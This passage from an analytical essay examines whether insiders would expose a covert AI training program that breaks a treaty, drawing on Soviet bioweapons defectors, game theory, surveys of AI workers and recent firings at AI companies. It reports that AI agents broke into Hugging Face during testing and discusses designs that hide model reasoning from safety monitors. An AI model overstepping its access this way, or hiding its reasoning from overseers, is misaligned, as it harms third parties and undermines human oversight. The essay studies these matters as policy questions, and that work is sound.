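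Some recruits were uneasy. A friend of Alibek's asked how doctors could do such work, and after about four months Alibek tried to leave by asking his father, a decorated veteran, to write to the defence minister requesting a transfer. The minister answered that the country couldn't spare Alibek, which told him that nobody else could do his job rather than that someone else would. He felt trapped at first and then flattered. Nobody else in his group left either.

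By the late 1980s he was in charge of hiding the program from foreign inspectors. He told PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* that he had strongly supported the program and considered the cover-up his major responsibility.

In December 1991 Alibek joined 12 other Soviet scientists, officers and diplomats on a visit to four American sites. Before they left, a military intelligence officer showed them satellite photographs, including one of a round building at Fort Detrick that looked like a test chamber. The building held a heap of road salt, which a colonel confirmed by tasting it. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet program. At a former weapons plant in Arkansas, Alibek found a notebook from 1973 on a dusty floor. Another colonel stopped the bus to climb a water tower that he had thought was suspicious.

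Alibek concluded that the Americans had no weapons program, but his superiors had already decided that they did. The head of Biopreparat, Yury Kalinin, had told one member of the delegation to come back with evidence of weapons whatever he saw. Alibek recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that a general had threatened to fire subordinates who found none. The delegation's ten-page report contained no such evidence, so Kalinin and a colleague attached a summary claiming that the report proved the program existed. Alibek called this the last straw and resigned from Biopreparat.

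His change of mind about the Americans probably wasn't the only cause. He had already fallen out with Kalinin and lobbied to close the Soviet program, and the Soviet Union was dissolving during the trip. His accounts of what he had believed also differ. He told Frontline that he had "strongly believed" in an American program until he went, but in his memoir he says he had dismissed American efforts until shortly before. He later worked for a biotechnology firm in Virginia, so he had reason to tell a story that would appeal to Americans.

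He didn't expose the program at once either. Learning that the rival was complying seems to have helped him quit, but he then took a job with a Kazakh bank. He told outsiders only when staying had become uncomfortable. He left for the United States later in 1992, after noticing signs of surveillance and turning down an offer connected with an old weapons plant in Kazakhstan.

### Testing the argument

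Whether the race argument works depends largely on what each side would do if it could be sure what the other would do. Suppose the researcher's country and its rival can each comply with the AI treaty or secretly build. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each pair is her country's ranking and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival complies | Rival builds |
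|---|---|---|
| **Her country complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Her country builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both sides most want both to comply. If the rival complies, her country does better by complying too (4 rather than 3). If the rival builds, her country does better by building (2 rather than 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will comply if it is confident that the other will. The race argument fails as long as somebody can supply that confidence.

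If the rival would most like to build alone (ranking that outcome 4 and mutual compliance 3), it will build no matter what her country does. Her country's best reply is then to build as well, so the argument holds. But if her own country would rather build alone, it will cheat even if the rival complies, and her manager can't truthfully call the program defensive.

In practice neither side is certain. Let $r$ be the chance that the rival is complying. Let $a$ be what her country loses by cheating on a rival that complies, and $b$ what it loses by complying while the rival cheats. Complying is the better choice if

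$$r > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a scientist thinks being left behind by a rival would be as bad as spoiling a working treaty, her country should comply whenever the rival is more likely than not to be complying. But if being left behind would be nine times as bad, her country should comply only when the probability that the rival is complying exceeds 90%. A manager who has convinced his staff that falling behind would be a disaster therefore needs to raise only a little doubt about the rival's compliance to make the case against complying.

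The formula also shows why people who fear ASI find the argument weak. If ASI would be just as deadly whoever built it, her country loses nothing more by staying out of the race, so $b$ is about zero and even a small chance that the rival is complying is enough reason not to build. If a second competitor makes everyone more reckless, $b$ is negative and building is a mistake whatever the rival does.

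If the researcher's report made her country stop, the country would move from the bottom row of the table to the top. Its outcome would improve from 3 to 4 if the rival is complying but worsen from 2 to 1 if the rival is building, so $B$, the good that exposure does, could be negative. An inspectorate that used her report to press for inspections on both sides might prevent that, but she couldn't count on it.

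The biological case suggests that building isn't always the best response, even to a rival that cheats. The United States was complying with the ban on biological weapons while the Soviet Union built them, and it didn't restart its own program when Pasechnik revealed this in 1989. It could hold back partly because it had nuclear weapons and because Nixon's advisers had long considered germ weapons impractical. A country that expected ASI to give its rival a decisive advantage would find it much harder to hold back.

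Building a weapon can also make a rival more likely to build one. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "security dilemma", in which each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. A covert program avoids provoking the rival only while it stays secret.

### Who tells insiders about the rival

Because the conclusion depends so heavily on $r$, a government can largely determine what its staff think by controlling what they hear about the rival. The researcher has only her manager's account of what the rival is doing. If she asks for evidence, he can say, perhaps truthfully, that it is secret.

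Alibek came to believe that the most senior Soviet officials had always known there was no serious American program, and had kept up the fiction to give the staff a sense of urgency. He inferred this from the quality of Soviet intelligence and doesn't cite a document. But officials wouldn't have needed to lie to everyone, because the first recruits who believed the story could pass it on sincerely. The researcher's manager may be just as sincere about a rival's AI program.

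Rotblat was better informed only because a well-placed friend trusted him. The inspectorate in the draft treaty would report to both governments, so good news about the rival would reach the researcher's leaders but might not reach her. It would help if the inspectorate also published what it found in each country. Staff could then compare its findings with what their managers told them, although a manager could always say that the rival had fooled the inspectors.

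Letting insiders inspect a rival's sites might persuade more of them that it has no secret program. On the American tour, the scientists were convinced sooner than the officers, perhaps because technical staff are better at recognising an inactive laboratory. After seeing the Utah site, Lev Sandakchiev, who ran a Soviet virus institute, said the Americans were "doing nothing here", while the leader of the military group decided they were hiding everything.

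An AI program would be harder to judge on a visit. Rust and dust are good evidence that a weapons plant has closed, but a data centre that stays within the treaty's cap looks just like one that exceeds it. Visitors would need trustworthy records of what the chips had done and some reason to think that there was no second site.

### The argument as AI leaders make it

AI companies and politicians already make the race argument in public, though no treaty yet limits what the companies build. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that this argument benefits the companies that make it. Their interest is a reason to check the claim about China, but it doesn't make the claim false.

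Anthropic makes a more cautious version of the argument. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads will shape the rules that govern it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that democracies must outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a near-frontier model, he told ChinaTalk that he still worried about a race between the United States and China, particularly an evenly matched one. He saw no conflict between that worry and his support for limits on chip exports to China.

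In September 2026, Amodei still held in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers, but he added that building it too fast was reckless and that companies must slow down. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian states. In the terms of the table, evaluators would raise each company's confidence that the others were complying. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

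However, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that Amodei also insisted a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Both governments reacted badly to the proposal, as Alberto records in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei's plan includes keeping advanced chips from China. Sakharov thought Stalin would have been just as suspicious of American restraint in the 1940s.

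Other critics doubt that the people leading a race should set its pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would therefore benefit Anthropic.

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also contains a stronger form of the individual argument. He recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all, and concluding that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build it. If many groups can build powerful AI, the worry is that someone less careful would do the work instead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi objects that a company that races to set a good example makes others race too, and he thinks its example falls far short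 of what safety requires.

This form of the argument could keep a worried engineer inside a covert program for years. She could tell herself that she makes the training runs safer and that reporting one would end her influence. She might be right if her managers listen to her. But unlike the claim that anyone could replace her, this argument gives her a reason to keep quiet as well as to stay.

AI workers today can check some of what their leaders say about China by reading Chinese researchers' papers and trying Chinese models. Under a treaty, they would see no forbidden models from a rival, whether it was complying or hiding them well.

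## What do AI workers think of military work and of speaking out?

A covert AI program would recruit from the people who build AI today. In past surveys, most American AI workers were willing to work for the military or had no strong feelings about it. In 2026, more than a thousand staff of AI companies asked their government to help slow the technology down, and a few resigned or spoke to reporters. Their skills and worries resemble those of the researcher with the training log, but their actions are only distantly comparable to exposing a covert program because they didn't have to reveal a state secret.

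### Views of military work

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed AI professionals for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and published the results in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, but only 160 replied.

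Aiken and colleagues asked respondents whether they felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. CSET later pointed out that only 7% were extremely negative, which is about ten people. The 4% response rate is a serious weakness, since people who dislike the military may have been more or less inclined to answer. However, the researchers tested an invitation that left out national defence, and it made no clear difference to the response rate.

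Willingness depended heavily on the project. Each respondent read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% (only eight of 19 people) for augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers. When asked for the best reason not to take military work, 59% mentioned doing harm.

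Workers might not object to a hidden training run in the same way, because it produces a model rather than a weapon. A manager could describe it as basic research or defence. Most respondents said they would be more willing to accept military funding if it paid only for basic research, and just over 40% said the same about defensive projects.

In the survey, 40% of AI workers who already felt positive about military work said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with only 9% of those who felt negative. Talk of a foreign rival may therefore mostly motivate people who would have taken the job anyway, though that would still be enough for a government that needs only a small staff.

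A smaller group of 75 rated how far they trusted organisations to develop AI in the public interest. They trusted intergovernmental organisations and the European Union more than the US government or military. They trusted the Chinese government least, and most didn't trust it at all. An international inspectorate might therefore start with some goodwill among American AI workers, but could lose it if it passed the workers' reports to Beijing, as the draft treaty would require.

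Only 17% of respondents always knew the source of a project's funding, and 31% knew it more than half the time. These were ordinary projects that nobody was trying to hide. An engineer can easily contribute to work she would object to without noticing, even before anyone tries to compartmentalise it.

Two other surveys also found that objections depend on how the military would use the technology. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons but objected less to other military uses, particularly logistics. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* describes a 2021 RAND Corporation survey of 1,178 software engineers from leading universities, large technology companies and defence contractors. Most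 were comfortable with many military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force without supervision. RAND's response rate was 1.1%, even lower than CSET's.

All three surveys are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the large Pentagon contracts that leading AI companies accepted in 2025. None included a question about whether respondents would expose a program their own government was hiding, so they provide no direct estimate of $s$, the chance that someone who knows of a violation reports it.

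Outsiders can't easily judge how much AI workers know about reporting channels. In mid-2025, OpenAI was still the only leading AI company that had published its whistleblowing policy. Federal employees who knew what the watchdog agencies did were somewhat more likely to have reported wrongdoing, so not knowing about these channels could reduce reporting among AI workers. An inspectorate could help by explaining its channel to every employee before anything went wrong.

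### Avoiding the project

Aiken and colleagues also asked people what they would do if their employer bid for the contract they had read about, and let them choose more than one action. Across all five contracts, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. The least popular choices were joining a public protest, resigning or threatening to resign, and speaking out publicly against the bid.

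Avoidance was the most common response to the battlefield contracts. Similarly, people said their past concerns about the Defense Department had most often affected where they worked or which projects they took, and had less often led them to speak out or dissuade others. These are self-reports, but the pattern resembles the behaviour of the Amsterdam students who refused to write the message but didn't report the study.

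If AI workers mostly object by avoiding a project, a covert program would lose many of its most likely whistleblowers before they learned anything worth reporting. Outsiders also learn very little from a refusal. If the researcher's friend turns down a job on her team because the recruiter won't describe the work, he has no log to show an inspector.

### What a signature is worth

In 2018 Google employees sent their chief executive a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify objects in drone footage automatically. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war." Reporters eventually counted about 4,000 signatures and roughly a dozen resignations. Google decided not to renew the contract. Microsoft employees also objected to a Pentagon contract that year, for cloud computing, but the company bid anyway and won.

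The protest shows that AI workers can change what their employer does without breaking the law. They could organise because Google let them discuss the contract on internal mailing lists, and news of it soon reached the press. In a covert program, discussing the work outside one's team would break security rules. Google's concession also didn't last, and in February 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

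A letter can also express loyalty to a company's leaders. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Many of them owned shares that could have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike, Cullen O'Keefe and Leopold Aschenbrenner apparently didn't sign, although Leike did call for the board to resign. All four had left OpenAI by May 2024. Not signing a letter that nearly all of one's colleagues support may be better evidence of independence than signing a critical letter with a thousand other people.

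The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 had only 13 signatories but came closest to addressing disclosure. The signatories asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, evidently because they thought even asking for this protection was risky. But the request covered company secrets, and a company can't promise immunity for revealing state secrets.

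Military contracts became an issue again in February 2026, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own companies to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the others would give in, and that this would work only if nobody knew where the others stood. Their letter supplied that information, in effect answering a race argument among companies. Staff of a covert program couldn't share where they stood across a border, and might not be able to even between two teams in the same building.

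A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July 2026 with more than 1,100 signatures, and by the autumn it had 1,386. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 were 8 to 10% of everyone employed at the leading AI companies, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Zvi quotes her post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

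The letter is good evidence that many AI workers want international limits, but weak evidence that they would defy their government to enforce them. Signing it wasn't disloyal, because the signatories were asking their own government to lead. It also put them in little conflict with their employers, since Altman and Dario Amodei had endorsed the general idea within two months. If the United States joined a treaty and then secretly broke it, the signatories might feel betrayed and see a large benefit, $B$, in exposing the program. But their signatures don't show how they would weigh that benefit against going to prison or being accused of helping China.

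### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The three were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that they had allegedly given an outside testing group details of how OpenAI builds its systems.

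The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is misbehaving. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led the writing of an influential paper on preserving researchers' ability to do this. By summer 2026 they feared companies would adopt new designs in which models did more of their reasoning out of sight.

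Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included the company's chief scientist. Balesni then wrote a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent his proposal to Greenblatt, after removing company secrets and getting OpenAI's permission to discuss it with him.

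Korbak dealt with Greenblatt for another reason. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

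On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

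They say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. The researchers describe being told different things:

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Too much contact with outside safety groups | He had permission and removed company secrets |
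| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, then opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said he received the reasons for his firing only verbally and without details. He believed the real reason was his campaign to keep AI systems' reasoning visible.

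OpenAI rejects this. In a statement on 9 October, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the three had violated clear policies and that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, which leaves the public without a clear reason for Wang's dismissal.

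Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published evidence of a serious leak, although it may have legal reasons not to. The researchers have an obvious interest in having their version believed, and their messages to Greenblatt may no longer exist. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees.

Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, notes that OpenAI had already fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks in April 2024. Aschenbrenner later said that OpenAI fired him for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. Zvi thinks that OpenAI looked worse because it told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, and that it may have been vaguer this time as a result.

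The effect on colleagues depends only partly on which account is true. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. The researchers' open letter asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. An engineer who can't tell which conversations are allowed is safest having none. Vague rules can therefore deter more than strict ones, and a government could use them to discourage contact with inspectors without forbidding it.

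In the inequality, the phone checks raised $q$, the chance of identification, for everyone who heard about them. They also showed that precautions can backfire, because people can't use deleted messages to prove their innocence. Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. For an insider in a covert program, merely having an encrypted app might attract suspicion, so an inspectorate should be wary of a reporting channel that leaves traces on people's phones.

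An insider with official permission to talk to inspectors would be in a similar position to the researchers. Korbak's employer chose him to deal with METR and then, he says, fired him over how he did it. If he is right, general permission for contact gave him little protection against a later complaint about the details. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would be safer in this respect.

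In response to the firings, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. That label fits neither side's account well. OpenAI says the three mishandled information, while the three say they disclosed no secrets and were doing their jobs. The case is therefore much better evidence about the risks of talking to outsiders than about how willing AI workers are to disclose secrets.

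The following month, on 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the assessors, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

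This rule is a reasonable safeguard against mistaken employees. In a treaty, though, it would let the accused government keep an insider's evidence out of a report by refusing to confirm it. The inspectors could announce the refusal, but in a project with eight staff that would reveal that somebody had talked. An inspectorate would do better to treat what employees say as a reason to look for independent evidence, such as the training logs.

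### Warnings that executives ignored

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reported that two other employees had emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the company could release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no further security measures.

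A spokesman told the newspaper that OpenAI took all safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. But the House Democrats said the company didn't mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress on 31 August.

These two employees gave internal information to outsiders without OpenAI's permission, which the three researchers say they did not do. The employees told the newspaper what had happened, and it saw the emails. They had raised the problem with their bosses first, as most federal employees who reported wrongdoing did. By the time the story appeared, the attack had shown that their worry was reasonable. In the inequality, this raised $p$, the chance that someone would believe them and act. A visible accident in a covert program might similarly persuade someone to take a failed internal warning to outsiders, though the damage would have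 begun by then.

An OpenAI employee who read the news that week would have learned that executives had ignored internal warnings and that the company had fired people over their contact with outsiders. OpenAI would dispute what this implies about the firings, but anyone who believed it would have reason to think that speaking up was futile and dangerous.

### From worry to disclosure

Even if many AI workers worry, sign letters or resign, it doesn't follow that any would disclose secrets. The available figures do get smaller from worrying to signing to resigning. In the 2023 survey of researchers from AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Wang guesses that 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. *Transformer* counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, including some whom the company had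 fired. These figures come from different groups, so they can't be multiplied together to predict how many people would disclose a secret.

People can worry about their work and still stay in the job for a long time. Before OpenAI fired him, Balesni wrote publicly that he worked there and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. He was trying to reduce that risk from inside, and if that worked, staying made sense. His beliefs would have made $B$ enormous in the researcher's calculation, yet he says he kept the company's secrets.

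Signing is slightly more informative, and there is a limit to how much. Let $D$ mean that someone would disclose a covert program and $S$ that they signed the letter. Then

$$P(D \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(S)} \le \frac{P(D)}{P(S)}$$

The inequality holds because $P(S \mid D)$ can't be more than 1. If 9% of staff signed, a signatory is at most about 11 times as likely to disclose as the average employee. If one employee in 1,000 would disclose, and all of those employees had signed, only about 1.1% of signatories would disclose. Signatories could be less likely to disclose than other staff, because someone seriously planning a disclosure has good reason to keep her name off public letters.

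Resigning can make disclosure more or less likely. It removes the fear of losing the job, which is part of $L$. Kokotajlo quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he was willing to give up his shares to stay free to criticise it. But a person who resigns also loses access to new evidence and may feel that she has done her duty. Two men who resigned drew a lot of attention with opinions alone. Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety when he resigned in 2024. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and publicly warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of human extinction.

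Open letters and public resignations let AI workers find out who agrees with them and how their employer will react. In a covert program, even an opinion could be a disclosure, because the program's existence is secret. The researcher couldn't post that she was leaving over an illegal training run without exposing it, and she couldn't circulate a petition about it outside her team. She would have to go almost directly from worrying privately to committing a crime, without knowing whether any colleague would support her.

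An insider may have signed *Pacing the Frontier* or posted her fears before joining the program. Either would be weak evidence that she might one day report the program, but whoever chose its staff could have seen that evidence too.

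## Do vetting and secrecy rules remove the people who would speak?

Vetting and secrecy rules could make exposure of a covert AI program much less likely, mostly because people with doubts stay away and few staff know enough to report anything. The rules are much worse at identifying the person who would speak. Most of the evidence comes from the US clearance system, which protects real state secrets but looks mainly for spies. It is therefore a fairly close analogy for how a covert AI program would choose its staff, but a looser one for which people its checks would catch.

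### How a secret program picks its staff

A covert program couldn't advertise, so its recruiters would probably start with people insiders already know and trust. In the United States, a candidate for secret work fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, travel, debts, drug use and past employers. Investigators compare the answers with official records and interview the candidate and people who know them. An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether to grant a clearance.

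Adjudicators apply 13 guidelines from the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines*, which took effect in June 2017. They must weigh everything they know about a person, good and bad, but resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Six of the guidelines matter most for loyalty and secrecy.

| Guideline | What can count against a candidate | How it might affect an AI researcher |
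|---|---|---|
| Allegiance | Supporting acts against the United States, or putting another country's interests first | Sympathy for the inspectorate could look like this to a suspicious official |
| Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that a foreign state could exploit | Common among AI researchers |
| Foreign preference | Acting for a foreign government or organisation against US interests | Past work for a foreign laboratory might raise questions |
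| Personal conduct | Lying to investigators, or releasing an employer's confidential information | A past leak from an AI company |
| Handling protected information | Telling secrets to unauthorised people, or looking at files beyond one's own job | Adding up logs that she had no need to read |
| Outside activities | Paid or volunteer work for any group that analyses defence or protected technology | Helping an AI safety nonprofit |

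None of these automatically bars a person. A researcher who had volunteered for a safety nonprofit could usually resolve the concern by stopping when security staff told her to, but she would still be just as worried about ASI.

The Security Executive Agent concedes that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for signs of disloyalty and clear the people who show none. Debts and foreign ties are common among the spies in Herbig's records. But someone with no debts, no relatives abroad and a clean record would probably pass, even if she would report her own government for breaking a treaty.

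Adjudicators also look for honest people who follow rules, and such people may take a treaty seriously too. It's unclear whether this makes cleared staff more likely than others to report wrongdoing, since nobody seems to have compared them.

A covert program could screen candidates by asking whether their country should keep to the treaty if its rival cheats, but the question hints at what the job involves, and the rejected candidates would leave with that hint. Recruiters could wait to ask until a candidate has a clearance and has signed a secrecy agreement, but a doubter would by then be partly inside the program.

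### The doubters who never join

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organisations come to be made up of similar people because people apply to places that suit them (attraction), employers pick those who seem to fit (selection), and those who don't fit leave (attrition). He and his colleagues later found some support for this among about 13,000 managers at 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation had more similar personality scores than chance would explain. The study didn't measure willingness to report wrongdoing, so applying the model to a covert program is an extrapolation.

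The people most likely to expose a covert AI program plausibly never join it, because AI workers who dislike a military contract mostly say they would avoid working on it. Their absence could make exposure much less likely. If 200 insiders each have an independent 1% chance of disclosing the program, the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%.

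Fairly mild filters can produce most of that drop. Suppose one AI engineer in ten is a doubter with a 10% chance of disclosing, and the rest would never disclose. Suppose also that each of Schneider's three processes removes half of the remaining doubters and nobody else.

| 200 staff chosen | Doubters among them | Average chance of disclosing | Chance that at least one discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
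| At random | 10% | 1% | 87% |
| After half the doubters decline to join | 5.3% | 0.53% | 65% |
| After vetting rejects half of the rest | 2.7% | 0.27% | 42% |
| After half of those who got in leave | 1.4% | 0.14% | 24% |

The last row is probably too favorable to the government. An engineer who leaves after a year still remembers what she saw, and she no longer has a job to lose. Attrition protects the secret only if doubters leave before they learn it, or if the government can keep them quiet afterwards. The government might therefore prefer to refuse a doubter's resignation and keep her where it can watch her.

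### Why 200 insiders aren't 200 separate chances

All these figures depend on each person deciding independently. In practice, the same office would use the same questions to pick all 200 people, and the same managers would tell them all the same thing about the rival. If the researcher's manager convinces her that the rival is cheating, he has probably convinced the engineer at the next desk too.

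Suppose each person has a 2% chance of disclosing if the staff distrust what managers tell them about the rival, and no chance if they believe it. If the two cases are equally likely, each person's average chance is still 1%. But the chance of exposure is 98% in the first case and zero in the second, so the average is 49% rather than 87%.

If each of $n$ people would speak with probability $s$, the chance of exposure is $1-(1-s)^n$. This curve flattens as $s$ rises, so a very willing group adds less to the chance of exposure than a very loyal group takes away. For the same average $s$, uncertainty about the whole group's willingness therefore makes exposure less likely than the formula suggests. Adding people from the same pool then raises the chance of exposure less than a treaty designer might hope, and one person with a different background could raise it more than another twenty similar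 colleagues.

The first person to speak can also influence colleagues to follow, as several of Mirzayanov's did. This helps an inspectorate because each additional person makes the first report more convincing.

### Screening for individuals

Screening is much less useful for identifying who will talk. Suppose 10,000 people do secret work and ten of them will one day disclose something. A test that catches 80% of future disclosers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag eight of the ten, along with 999 people who would have kept the secret. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged would be future disclosers.

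The polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions, probably does worse. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a similar example with ten spies among 10,000 employees, assuming better accuracy than the research supports. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. A more lenient test would fail only 39 loyal employees but let eight of the spies pass.

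People usually cite these numbers as an argument against polygraphs, and the argument is strong for an employer that values its staff. A government choosing 200 people for a covert program from 10,000 candidates might not care, because it can turn away everyone who fails without ever finding out which of them were disloyal. The last column below gives the chance that 200 people picked at random from those who pass include at least one future discloser, counting the committee's spies as future disclosers.

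| Test | Disclosers it flags | Loyal people it flags | Chance of at least one discloser among the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 80% caught, 10% wrongly flagged | 8 | 999 | 4% |
| Sensitive polygraph | 8 | 1,598 | 5% |
| Lenient polygraph | 2 | 39 | 15% |

So a test too inaccurate to justify accusing anyone could still remove about four-fifths of the people who would disclose. I think this matters more for a covert program than the false alarms do, although the table is close to a best case for the government because it assumes that a test can identify people who haven't done anything yet. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy were about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The committee found no plausible theory connecting, say, past drug use with revealing secrets later. It also worried that people could be trained to beat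 the test, and noted that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react as liars do.

William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed newer studies of the comparison question technique, the best-known way of running a polygraph test, in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018). They found that the quality of the research had barely improved and that the 2003 conclusions still stood, although supporters of the technique claimed at least 90% accuracy.

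US agencies have kept using polygraphs anyway. Congress told the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to revamp its program in light of the 2003 report. Several years later, the options under discussion still ranged from expanding the tests to abolishing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009). Under the adjudicative guidelines, officials can't refuse a clearance solely because of an examiner's reading of the charts.

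A polygraph can keep people quiet even if it detects nothing, as long as they believe it works. The 2003 committee found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a non-working one they think is real. The researcher might therefore stay away from the inspectorate because she expects an examiner to ask whether she has been there. The compulsory visits that Baker and colleagues propose would make that question useless, since every employee could truthfully answer yes. The examiner would have to ask what she told the inspectors, and that question would breach the treaty much more obviously.

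### Motives that form later

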